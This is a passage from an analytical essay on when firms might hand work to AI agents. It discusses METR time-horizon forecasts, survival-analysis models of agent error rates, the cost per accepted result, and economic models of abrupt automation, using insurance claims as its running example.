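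The panel's question also shows how much Kokotajlo's forecast relies on acceleration. If the time horizon doubles every four months, agents must reach eight hours in autumn 2025 to reach one year in mid-2028. The panel was still forecasting the eight-hour mark in 2026. So his forecast holds only if the doubling time shortens or the one-year requirement is too high.

Success on 80% of eight-hour programming tasks is a well-defined milestone, but the institute didn't ask what firms would do when agents reached it. The experts don't seem to think this milestone is close to full replacement of staff. Their median date for artificial general intelligence, on a demanding definition and assuming it arrives this century, is 2050. That leaves twenty years between an agent that can usually do a day's programming and one that could take over most desk jobs.

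### Every task or every occupation

A 2023 survey of AI academics appears to separate what machines can do from what happens to jobs. According to the AI Futures Project, the median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable.

"Automatable" describes what machines could do, so an occupation can be fully automatable while every firm still employs people in it. Neither question is about when employers would make the switch, so the wording doesn't support reading the 69 years between the two forecasts as the time firms would take to adopt the technology.

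The two answers are also hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every possible task should be able to do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Respondents may have pictured tasks as short, separate pieces of work, and occupations as also including the decisions that connect them, such as which file a claims handler opens next or when to stop arguing with a repairer. But those decisions are also tasks, so "every possible task" includes them.

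Respondents to the survey also gave very different forecasts depending on whether the question fixed a year and asked for a probability, or fixed a probability and asked for a year. The 69-year gap is therefore much better evidence about the effect of wording than about the delay in adoption. To measure that delay, a survey would have to ask the same people two questions about one job, such as when an agent could do a claims handler's work more cheaply and when half of insurers would have stopped employing claims handlers.

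### Whether any forecast dates a handover

Kokotajlo's one-year requirement comes closest to stating the horizon at which a firm hands over a whole function. It concerns software engineering at a leading AI company, but the automated coder is defined by a choice that no company has to make.

Suppose an insurer's forty claims handlers could settle 400 claims a day without AI, its agents could settle 400 without the handlers, and together they could settle 600. If the agents improved any further, an insurer that had to choose one group would keep the agents. But it can keep both, and it should as long as the extra 200 claims are worth more than the handlers cost. Similarly, an automated coder could arrive without any company dismissing its engineers.

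Uplift has a related weakness, which a reader raised in the comments on the AI Futures Project post. It measures how much AI speeds up programmers, so it doesn't apply to a company that has none. One reply was that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift indicates how close it is to doing all of it. The reader answered that a programmer who plans a component and asks AI to build it is doing something different from a manager who only asks for a result. He suggested checking how much coding experience staff have at small companies that successfully release software. If companies with no experienced coders started to succeed, that would be direct evidence that software development can run without them.

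The group's broader milestone is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, such a system could fully automate 95% of US remote jobs, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The milestone covers far more functions, but it has no time horizon, and the three-month preparation period leaves out most of the integration problem that an ordinary insurer faces.

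Kokotajlo reads time horizon in a way that would make it a decision rule. A company should hire a person for coding tasks much longer than the agent's horizon and use the agent for much shorter ones. METR's figures measure success rates, not the task length at which an agent and a person cost the same. If they did measure that, an insurer with equivalent figures for claims could look up which claims to hand over.

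Without a stated link between horizon and handover, a forecast of one can't be turned into a forecast of the other. The claim that handover happens once agents reach some threshold also becomes hard to refute. If agents reached a one-year horizon and AI companies kept all their engineers, a defender could reply that the threshold was really ten years.

To test the claim, a forecast would have to name the business function, the time horizon agents must reach, and the delay before firms hand the function over. It might predict that within a year of agents reaching an 80% time horizon of eight hours on insurance claims, half of large insurers will settle windscreen claims with no human check. Scoring this forecast would require measuring agents' time horizon on insurance claims.

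## How errors accumulate over a long task and what a finished task costs

To base a decision on a 50% time horizon, an insurer must first work out how often the agent would succeed on tasks as long as the insurer's own. It must then work out what each correct result would cost, including the cost of failures.

### The half-life of an agent

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest way to make the first conversion. Ord, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, borrowed it from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. The central quantity in survival analysis is the hazard rate, which here means the chance that an agent that has not yet failed will make a fatal error in the next minute of a task. The minutes are those a skilled human would need, as in METR's measurements. Ord assumed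 that the hazard rate stays constant throughout the task.

Let q be the agent's chance of getting through any one minute. To complete a task of t minutes it must get through all of them, so its chance of success is q multiplied by itself t times. If T50 is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, success at any other length is

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T50)

An agent's success rate halves with every additional T50, or half-life, of task length. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

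An agent that can do one day's work may not be able to do two days' work, because errors accumulate. If it has a 50% chance of getting each day's work right, it has only a 25% chance of getting both days right. This applies only to connected work, in which an error on Monday ruins Tuesday's work.

The same formula gives the horizon at any success rate p as T50 × ln p ÷ ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. Each further "nine" of reliability divides the horizon by ten. METR first reported that horizons were doubling every seven months. Ord calculated that at that pace, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

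Ord's curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord's half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, a difference he considered within the margin of error.

Human results didn't fit the constant-hazard curve. The people who attempted METR's tasks succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time at twelve hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard predicts about 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% because it halves success each time the length doubles, instead of with each added hour and a half. Correcting this strengthens his point.) Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing earlier mistakes. Another explanation he raised is that the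 data mix people of different ability, and the weaker ones fail early, so those still going at twelve hours are mostly the strong ones.

### When the hazard falls during the task

In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant hazard for agents as well. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the next simplest in survival analysis, which adds one number, k:

S(t) = exp(−ln 2 · (t/T50)^k)

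If k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a machine part that wears out. Ord reported in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that every AI model had a k below 1, with most near 0.6, while the figure for humans was about 0.37. Newer models had stretched the whole curve towards longer tasks, but k had hardly changed.

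If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower k does better on tasks longer than that horizon and worse on shorter ones. Firms mostly want success rates well above 50%, so they would hand over tasks shorter than the horizon. Ord's revision, in which the hazard falls during a task, therefore suggests that agents are further from working unchecked than the half-life model suggested.

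An agent that gets through the first hour may have become safer because it has understood the job, but the mixing explanation works here too. Suppose an agent always fails on a tenth of an insurer's claims, in the first few minutes, and never fails on the rest. Across all claims, the hazard would start high and drop to zero, although the agent had learned nothing. The insurer could have its staff handle the claims on which the agent predictably fails, but a curve fitted to a whole suite of tasks can't show whether an agent's failures are predictable.

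### Claude Opus 4.5 at five standards of reliability

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes (nearly five hours) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original suite of tasks. If the hazard were constant, the 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, more than three times the measured figure. The falling-hazard curve passes through both measured points when (27/289)^k = ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, which gives a k of about 0.48.

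The table extends both curves to other success rates. Its last two columns show how long each horizon would take to reach 289 minutes if all horizons doubled every four months and k stayed the same.

| Success rate required | Horizon, constant hazard | Horizon, k = 0.48 | Wait, constant hazard | Wait, k = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes | none | none |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.5 years | 1.1 years |
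| 90% | 44 minutes | 5.6 minutes | 0.9 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 2.5 seconds | 2 years | 4.3 years |
| 99.9% | 25 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 3.1 years | 6.6 years |

An insurer that could tolerate failure on one in five tasks of this length would wait between six months and a little over a year, while one that could tolerate only one in a hundred would wait two or four years for the same agent, improving at the same pace. The error rate a firm can tolerate therefore affects its crossing date as much as how fast agents improve.

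The waits differ because each doubling of the horizon lowers the hazard by a different amount under the two curves. Under either curve, the agent's total hazard over a 289-minute task must fall about 69-fold to reach 99% success. If the hazard is constant, each doubling halves the total, so the agent needs about six doublings. With k at 0.48, each doubling cuts the total by only 28%, so it needs about thirteen.

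The numbers in the bottom rows are too far outside the data to take literally, and no real task takes a person a fiftieth of a second. They are also very sensitive to k, which here comes from just two points. If k were 0.6, the 99% horizon would be 15 seconds instead of 2.5. The fit to all of Opus 4.5's results gave a k similar to other agents', which puzzled Ord because the wide gap between the model's 50% and 80% horizons suggested a lower one.

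The 99% horizon also depends on which curve is fitted to the data. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. He leans towards the Weibull, which he finds more plausible before looking at the data, but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. A firm that needs a 99% horizon would have to test the agent on the firm's own work.

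### Whether mistakes lead to more mistakes

An agent's earlier mistakes might also make later ones more likely, so its work could get worse over a long task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task so easy that missing knowledge or bad planning could not explain a failure. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

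All but the two smallest models in the first experiment were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its existing total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying forward an earlier mistake doesn't by itself explain the drop.

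The decline might have come from the growing length of the transcript or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, the smaller models did worse than at the start, so length alone lowers their accuracy somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely avoided that problem. But the more errors the researchers planted, the worse the models did, and greater size didn't help. The researchers call this effect "self-conditioning". They suggest it occurs because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes probably continues with more of them.

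By contrast, Qwen3's "thinking" versions, which are trained to reason at length before they answer, had steady accuracy on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing old turns from the transcript helped the ordinary models. Telling models to recheck their work gave mixed results because they sometimes made new errors while rechecking.

So the answer depends on the kind of model. For the reasoning models that did best in these tests, it appears to be no, at least for sums. Evidence from realistic work is less clear. The researchers read failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which sets research questions for a general assistant, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. These figures rest on judgements about why an agent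 repeated itself, which it may also do because the task is too hard.

Self-conditioning also can't make an agent's first mistake happen sooner, because the transcript contains no mistakes until then. The effect matters for jobs that can tolerate small mistakes. An agent that misdates one invoice in a fire claim has done little harm, but if that mistake makes a second and third more likely, the file may end up unusable.

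The same paper shows why a tiny gain in accuracy can look like a jump in capability. If each step succeeds with probability p and no error is repaired, an agent's chance of an error-free run falls to s after ln s ÷ ln p steps. At 99% accuracy per step, that chance falls to half after about 69 steps, and at 99.9% after about 693. In a test of how many additions models could do in one go with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If their errors were independent, GPT-5 made errors on about 0.01% of steps and Sonnet on about 0.05%. Both would get full marks on a short test, although GPT-5 could do a job five times as long.

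This gives some support to the idea that gradual progress can quickly take an agent past a threshold. The support is limited because real work offers many possible actions and several acceptable plans, and because Sinha and colleagues consider improvement on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

### The price of an accepted result

The costs that enter into cost parity fit into one formula. Suppose an attempt costs c to run and v to check, and that it is right with probability p. The check passes every correct result but misses a share m of the wrong ones, and each wrong result that slips through does damage D. The firm reruns whatever it rejects. The cost of an accepted result is then

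(c + v + (1 − p)·m·D) ÷ (p + (1 − p)·m)

The numerator is what the firm expects to spend or lose on one attempt, and the denominator is the chance that it accepts the result. If the check is perfect, the formula simplifies to (c + v) ÷ p, which is the cost of an attempt multiplied by the average number of attempts. If there is no check, it becomes c + (1 − p)·D.

Suppose an agent handles the earlier $20 pet claim, costing $1 to run and $2 to check, and assume for simplicity that the human handler makes no mistakes. The agent gets 95% of claims right, and the check misses a fifth of the agent's errors. If a wrong payout costs $400, an accepted result costs about $7.30 on average. If a wrong payout costs $4,000, an accepted result costs about $45, and the insurer should keep its handler. In either case, making the agent free to run would save only about a dollar per accepted result.

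Without any check, the insurer could tolerate an error rate of $19 ÷ D, where D is the cost of a mistake. That is nearly 5% when a mistake costs $400 and about 0.5% when it costs $4,000. On the curves for Opus 4.5, cutting errors to a tenth takes 3.3 doublings of the horizon with a constant hazard and about seven with a falling one. At four months per doubling, a tenfold increase in the cost of a mistake delays the switch by 13 months with a constant hazard or 28 with a falling one. So the insurer could hand over two types of claim more than two years apart, even if they take the same time and need the same skill, purely because mistakes on one cost more.

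### Whether long tasks become unaffordable

Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, combined Ord's half-life model with the price of running agents. In this model, each added half-life of task length halves the success rate, which doubles the expected number of attempts per success. The agent's cost per success therefore rises exponentially with task length, while a person's wages rise only in proportion to it. Beyond some length, the agent must cost more than the person, and Stakenborg argues that cheaper computing can't move that point much.

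As an illustration with invented prices, suppose a handler costs $40 an hour, while an agent costs $4 to run and $4 to check for each hour of task length, and the check is perfect. An attempt then costs a fifth of what the handler costs, so the agent is cheaper if it succeeds more than one time in five. With Opus 4.5's 289-minute half-life, the agent is cheaper for tasks up to about 11 hours long. On a factory fire that takes an adjuster sixty hours, it would need about 5,600 attempts, costing $2.7 million, compared with $2,400 in wages at $40 an hour. Making the agent free to run would raise the break-even point from 11 hours to only 16, because each attempt would still have to be checked. Doubling its half-life would raise it to 22.

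A falling hazard changes this a good deal. With k at 0.48, the break-even point is 28 hours, and the factory fire takes about ten attempts and costs $4,900. That is twice the adjuster's wages instead of a thousand times. Free computing now moves the break-even point to 59 hours, slightly further than a doubled horizon would. Stakenborg's claim about prices is right if the hazard is constant, but it doesn't survive Ord's change of mind intact. (Stakenborg published an updated version a day after the original, following a comment from Ord.)

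Checkpoints do more to limit the exponential effect of task length. Suppose the insurer divides the fire claim into thirty two-hour pieces, checks each one and redoes only those that fail. An agent with Opus 4.5's horizon gets a two-hour piece right 75% of the time if the hazard is constant and 63% if it falls. The whole claim then costs about $640 or $760, respectively, well below the adjuster's $2,400. A claim twice as long would cost twice as much, because it would have twice as many pieces, each with the same success rate.

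This requires work that can be divided into separate parts and errors that show up at the next check. Software often meets both conditions, since programmers can run tests on each component. A fire insurance claim may not, because if the agent misreads an exclusion in hour three, every later part can look sound until the policyholder's lawyer objects in hour fifty. The agent has then failed a fifty-hour task, regardless of how many checks it passed.

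A firm that still has staff can spend less by letting the agent try once and passing its failures to a person. In the example, this saves money whenever the agent succeeds more than one time in five, the same condition as before. It also works when the agent fails on the same files every time and more attempts would achieve nothing. On tasks beyond the break-even point, the insurer doesn't use the agent at all, so it pays an adjuster $2,400 for a fire claim instead of the $2.7 million the agent would cost. A firm in full AI operation would bear the exponential cost, because it has nobody to pass the file to. Expensive failures on long tasks therefore give a firm little reason to delay its first handovers, but much more reason to keep its last few experts.

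The other half of the claim, that human cost rises in proportion to task length, is also an idealisation. On METR's twelve-hour tasks, people succeeded a little over 20% of the time, so an employer who had to pay for every failure would spend nearly five attempts' wages on each success. An insurer's own staff, who know its files and systems, should do much better, but they don't succeed every time either.

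### What agents have actually cost

The best public comparison of agents' costs with wages for the same tasks comes from a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart shows how each agent's horizon grows with spending on computing. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used it to calculate agents' hourly rates, dividing the cost of an attempt by the time a person would need for the task. The human software engineers on the chart cost $120 an hour.

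At their cheapest, the agents cost between 40 cents an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3. They cost much more near the limit of what they could do. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour, and o3 reached $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. These prices are per attempt, and half of the attempts failed, so each success cost about twice as much. On two-hour tasks, GPT-5 therefore cost around $240 for each hour of finished work, double the engineer's rate, not including the cost of checking the work.

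Ord concluded that the growth in time horizons partly reflects higher spending, and that practical use will lag increasingly far behind METR's trend. He was cautious about the OpenAI figures because METR's prices for those models seemed to be estimates and might be several times too high. The chart also covers only a handful of models, so it is moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising but weak evidence of how fast.

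Ord compared models that were at the frontier when they came out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, objects in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that a firm can wait for costs to fall. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost was about a third of what it had been.

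Both can be right, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress*, using a much larger set of prices. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged, for dates between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a fixed score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell by a factor of five to ten a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of three to 18 a year, because they were larger and reasoned at greater length. The programming estimate is the least certain because it is based on only 19 models.

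Prices therefore fall for a firm if the work it wants done stays the same, and rise if it keeps giving agents the hardest work they can manage. An insurer automating pet claims pays less per claim over time, while one that hands factory fire claims to agents as soon as any agent can handle them pays more.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reports a far slower decline. Zhu used 21,024 posted prices to estimate how price per token varies with a model's capability, and tracked the price of constant capability from January 2025 to July 2026. It fell by about 40% a year, with a wide margin of error, and did not fall at all in the last seven months. The results differ partly because Gundlach and colleagues followed the cheapest way to reach a score, including token use, while Zhu's main figure covers the whole range of models and doesn't account for how many tokens a job takes.

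A firm needs to know the cost per finished task. Zhu did not establish that this cost had declined, and withdrew a result from an earlier version of the paper. This doesn't show that the cost stopped falling, because all the token counts came from one measurement in the summer of 2026 and couldn't reveal whether models had begun to use fewer tokens. Epoch AI announced in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling thirteenfold a year. Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models behind a thirteenfold estimate by Epoch's researchers, too few to test it.

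In Zhu's figures, the price of any given model fell only about 7% a year, and almost all the improvement came from new models that offered more for similar money. An insurer that tests one agent and then sticks with it therefore gets very little of that improvement. To get the rest, it must keep switching models and test each replacement on the insurer's own claims. Epoch AI cautions that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle and to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A cheaper model with the same score may therefore make more of the rare errors that matter most to a firm that has stopped checking the agent's work.

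If prices do fall five- to tenfold a year, running costs will delay a handover only briefly. GPT-5's cost on two-hour tasks would fall from $120 an hour to between $12 and $24 after one year and at most $5 after two. If an engineer paid $120 an hour spends six minutes checking each hour's worth of the agent's work, the checking costs $12, and it will still cost $12 in two years. By then checking would make up most of the bill, and the firm could reduce it only by checking less, which it can't safely do until the agent makes fewer mistakes or the mistakes cost less.

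## Economic models of abrupt switching

An insurer often can't hand one step of a claim to an AI agent and leave the rest alone, because the cost of handing over that step depends on who does the steps around it. Comparing the cost of staff and agents one task at a time ignores this dependence. Several economic models start from it and explain why a firm might change little for years and then reassign many steps at once, even though agents improve gradually. The models give weaker support to a sudden change across the economy, which needs further assumptions about how firms differ and affect one another.

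### When the quality of every step multiplies

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed the "O-ring theory", named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, from the newsletter aleximas, explains that if a product needs many steps and each must go well, the qualities of the steps multiply instead of adding up. For example, an accurate valuation of a damaged roof is worth nothing if the insurer then pays the wrong person.

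Because the chances of getting each step right multiply, improving one step is worth more when the other steps are more reliable. Suppose an insurance claim passes through three steps, staff get each one right 80% of the time, and the claim is worth $100 to the insurer if all three are right and nothing otherwise. The average claim is then worth $51.20. A machine that gets each step right 90% of the time adds $6.40 if it takes over one step, another $7.20 if it takes over a second, and another $8.10 if it takes over the third. If the machine costs $7 more per step than the staff, replacing one step loses 60 cents per claim, replacing two loses 40 cents, and replacing all three gains 70 cents. As the machine improves, the insurer should keep staff on all three steps until the machine gets 89.7% of steps right, then hand over all three at once.

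*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) proves a general version of this result. In its model, an expert assigns tasks either to novices or to machines that do them better. Because task qualities multiply, automating each task raises the gain from automating the next, so it is always best to automate either all of the automatable tasks or none. Sufficiently able experts automate all of them even if novices would work for free, because a novice's mistakes would spoil these experts' more valuable work.

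Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a limit on the worker's time. A worker divides a fixed day among several tasks, and a machine can take over any of them at a given quality. The worker then has more time for the remaining tasks and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the "focus" mechanism. Because automating one task changes the return to automating the others, a firm may have to adopt several machines together, even when machine quality improves smoothly.

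The example of a worker with five equal tasks shows how the bundle arises. In aleximas's set-up, the quality of a task is proportional to the time spent on it. If a machine takes over one task and does it as well as the worker did, the worker can spend 25% more time on each of the other four, and output rises to 1.25⁴, or about 2.4 times the original. Output reaches 4.6 times the original with two tasks automated and 6.25 times with three. The first machine therefore adds 1.4 times the original output, the second 2.2 times and the third 1.6 times. If each machine costs 1.5 times the original output, buying one loses money, but buying two or three makes money.

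If the machines start out worse than the worker and improve slowly, the firm automates nothing until they reach about 93% of the worker's original quality. It then automates two tasks at once and adds a third at about 99%. The gains in this example are implausibly large, since twice the time rarely produces twice the quality. A weaker focus effect would make the bundles of tasks automated together smaller or eliminate them.

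The same mechanism protects the last human tasks from automation. With three of the five tasks automated, the worker spends half the day on each of the other two and does them 2.5 times as well as before. If a machine that only matched the worker's original quality took over both, output would fall from 6.25 to 1.

Wages have the opposite effect. As aleximas points out, a firm has much more reason to spend $10 million automating a task when it is the last one in the job than when nineteen others remain, because only the last one frees the whole salary. A reader of the newsletter concludes that such jobs will disappear with "extreme abruptness", as firms wait until others have worked out how to automate nineteen tasks and then complete the automation overnight. That seems right for jobs in which extra attention is worth little, such as keying in invoices. But an adjuster who negotiates fire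 settlements may produce more with the time that agents free up than the insurer would save by dismissing her.

Tasks can also depend on each other through learning. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper, assumes that doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. It finds that automating the first few of these related tasks adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them for the practice. Automating the rest adds more, because the firm can then use the automation fully. For instance, a claims handler who stops reading repair invoices may become worse at arguing with garages, so the insurer gains little until an agent can do the arguing too.

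A firm can partly choose how closely its tasks depend on each other. *AI Adoption and Systemwide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb) finds that using AI makes a firm's decisions more varied, which causes problems when decisions in different parts of the firm interact. A modular organisation, in which tasks are independent, limits these problems. For example, an insurer whose pet and fire teams share nothing can automate one without disturbing the other. A tightly connected firm has to change the whole system at once, so the change is larger but may start much later. AT&T took nearly a century to automate its telephone exchanges.

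### One check for a run of steps

The O-ring models leave out checking, which accounts for much of the cost of using agents. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) builds its model around it. In the model, a job is a fixed sequence of steps, and a person can do each step by hand or have AI do it and check the result. The firm can also have AI do several consecutive steps, called a chain, and have a person check only the last one.

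If AI succeeds on the steps of a chain with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on up to qₙ, and one check takes t hours, the expected human time is

t ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

because the firm reruns the whole chain until it succeeds. (This is the earlier formula for the cost of an accepted result, with free computing and a check that never misses.) A longer chain needs fewer checks but more reruns.

This trade-off can lead a firm to use AI for a step that AI does badly. In one of the paper's examples, the first step takes 25 units of time whether a person does it or checks it, and AI succeeds at it 95% of the time. The second takes a person 6 units, and AI succeeds only 30% of the time. The third takes 8 units by hand or 4 to check, and AI succeeds 90% of the time. If the firm considers each step separately, it should leave the first two to the person, and the work takes 35.4 units in total. Chaining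 all three steps with AI takes 15.6. The chain fails about three times in four, but it still saves time because the person only makes the 4-unit check at the end and no longer spends 25 units on the first step.

The order of the steps also affects how much AI a firm uses. In another example, four steps alternate between ones that AI does fairly well and ones it does badly, and the cheapest arrangement uses no AI. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are placed next to each other, a single check covers both and AI takes them over. An insurer could therefore raise its use of AI by reordering the steps in processing a claim, without changing the agent or the steps themselves.

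### A ten-step claim

A simplified case with illustrative numbers shows where the thresholds come from. A water-damage claim has ten steps, each taking a handler one hour. An agent succeeds at each step with probability p, independently of the others. Checking a chain of steps takes one hour whatever its length and always detects any failure. If there is a failure, the agent reruns the chain. Running the agent costs nothing.

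The cheapest arrangement comes from working forwards through the claim. If C(k) is the lowest human time for the first k steps, then C(0) is zero and C(k) is the smaller of two numbers:

- C(k − 1) + 1, if a person does step k by hand
- the lowest value of C(k − L) + 1 ÷ p^L, if step k ends a chain of L steps

A chain of L steps replaces L hours of work and takes 1 ÷ p^L hours to check, so it saves time when the per-step reliability p is above the L-th root of 1 ÷ L. A single step would need perfect reliability just to break even, since checking it takes as long as doing it. As p rises, chains of three steps are the first to save time, above 0.693, followed by chains of two or four, above 0.707.

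| Success rate per step | Cheapest arrangement | Human hours per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.693 | All ten steps by hand | 10 |
| 0.693 to 0.724 | Three chains of three steps, one step by hand | 10, falling to 8.9 |
| 0.724 to 0.781 | Two chains of three and one of four | 8.9, falling to 6.9 |
| 0.781 to 0.871 | Two chains of five | 6.9, falling to 4 |
| Above 0.871 | One chain of ten, checked at the end | 4, falling towards 1 |

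Nine of the ten steps move to the agent at the first threshold. At 0.871 the last intermediate check is removed, leaving one person to check the finished claim.

The assignment of work jumps at each threshold, but the time a claim takes changes gradually. At a reliability of 0.693, the insurer saves nothing by handing over nine steps, and at 0.70 it saves about 15 minutes on a ten-hour claim. The value of further improvement also jumps. Just below 0.871, another percentage point of reliability saves about 14 minutes, and just above it, about 28. Demirer and colleagues call these points "reorganization thresholds" and prove that the return to better AI never falls at one and usually rises.

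An insurer therefore loses very little by reacting late. If reorganising were worthwhile only for a saving of at least 30%, the insurer would keep every step with its staff until p reached about 0.78, then give all ten steps to the agent at once. The cost of reorganising, which Chatterji and colleagues also emphasise, delays the switch and makes it bigger.

In the model of Demirer and colleagues, a person always verifies the end of a chain. Full AI operation requires removing this final check, which means estimating the loss from failures that nobody notices. Suppose each one causes the insurer a loss equivalent to 100 hours. Without the check, the expected loss is 100 × (1 − p¹⁰) hours, and with it the insurer spends 1 ÷ p¹⁰ hours. Dropping the check is better for the insurer only when p reaches about 0.999 and 99% of whole claims come out right. If the loss from an unnoticed failure were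 ten hours, the threshold would be about 0.988.

Ord's half-life model converts these thresholds into waiting times, because each doubling of an agent's horizon halves its hazard rate. At one doubling every four months, the agent's reliability would rise from 0.693 to 0.871 in about six months, and the human work on a claim would fall from ten hours to four. Reaching 0.999 would take another 28 months, or about five years on the falling-hazard curve for Opus 4.5. In this example, the move to long chains takes much less time than the move to unchecked work, which saves only the last of the original ten hours.

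The first switch is so large partly because the model assumes identical steps, which all become ready for AI together. If some steps in a claim were harder than others, their thresholds would spread out. Quicker checks would also make the start more gradual. If a check took 15 minutes, the insurer would use AI for separately checked steps once p passed 0.25, but wouldn't join steps into chains until p reached 0.5.

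The length of the final check matters most. If checking took an hour for every step in the chain, a chain would never save time here, because checking would take as long as doing the work. Demirer and colleagues note that their mechanism still works if each step adds some checking time, provided it is less than the step would take on its own. A reviewer can quickly see whether a letter is clear, but she may have to read most of the file to see whether an agent has applied the right exclusion.

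### Whether AI work clusters

Demirer and colleagues tested whether steps done by AI sit next to each other in real jobs. They took about 18,000 tasks from O*NET, an American database of the tasks in each occupation, and used millions of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to mark the ones that people already use AI for. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put each occupation's tasks in a plausible order.

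Runs of AI tasks averaged 1.45 tasks. That is short, but longer than the runs that appeared when the researchers shuffled the order of tasks a thousand times or swapped tasks between similar occupations. They repeated the test on 525 groups of business processes, which is a useful check because practitioners, not a language model, had written down the order. Runs there averaged 1.16 steps, again longer than chance would produce.

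Neighbouring tasks might simply be alike, in which case AI would do both even if chaining had no benefit. To address this, the researchers compared similar tasks in different occupations. After they controlled for the type of occupation or task, a task was four to six percentage points more likely to be done by AI if a neighbouring task was too. Tasks two places away made no clear difference, which is consistent with the chains being short. The researchers describe the results as associations, not causal effects.

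They also tested whether AI is used less when AI-ready steps are scattered than when they are adjacent. It was used less in the practitioners' processes, but the estimate in O*NET was close to zero, perhaps because the guessed order of all the tasks in an occupation is less accurate than the guess of which tasks are next to a given one.

This is moderate evidence that a step's position affects whether AI does it, but not that switching is sudden, because the data are a snapshot and cannot show steps moving to AI together. The conversations also don't show whether a person checked the intermediate results, so two AI tasks in a row may not be a chain in the model's sense. Most runs are only one task long, so few jobs seem to have passed even the first threshold in the ten-step example.

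### Replacing people or keeping some

The Human-AI Substitution Principle of Banerjee and Singh, which gives each task to a human or an AI, whichever is cheaper, leads to abrupt transitions through a shorter argument. They explicitly assume that the cost of AI capability rises no faster than the cost of human skill. A firm pays more for an expert than for a trainee, whereas a trained AI system costs little more to run on expert work. The model also allows mixed organisations. If some tasks are much riskier than others to give to AI, people keep those tasks permanently, even if no rule requires it.

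*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) starts from nearly the opposite premise. AI accuracy improves predictably with more data, larger models and more computing, but each improvement costs more than the one before, so near-perfect accuracy may cost orders of magnitude more than good accuracy. Firms in this model choose how accurate to make the AI and leave the remaining work to staff. Partial automation is often the cheapest choice, and Li and colleagues expect it to persist because the final gains in accuracy cost more than the labour they save.

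Suppose an insurer spends $1 million a year on staff for pet claims. An AI system with an error rate of e leaves a share e of the work to staff and costs $10,000 ÷ e a year. At a 10% error rate, the insurer pays $100,000 for the AI and $100,000 for staff. Cutting errors to 1% would save another $90,000 in wages and add $900,000 to the cost of the AI, so the insurer stops at 10%. If the AI then becomes four times cheaper, the best error rate halves. The staff shrink steadily, but no threshold removes the last of them. (There is a jump at the beginning. If the AI cost more than $250,000 ÷ e, the insurer would not use it at all, and at that price it would hand over half the work at once.)

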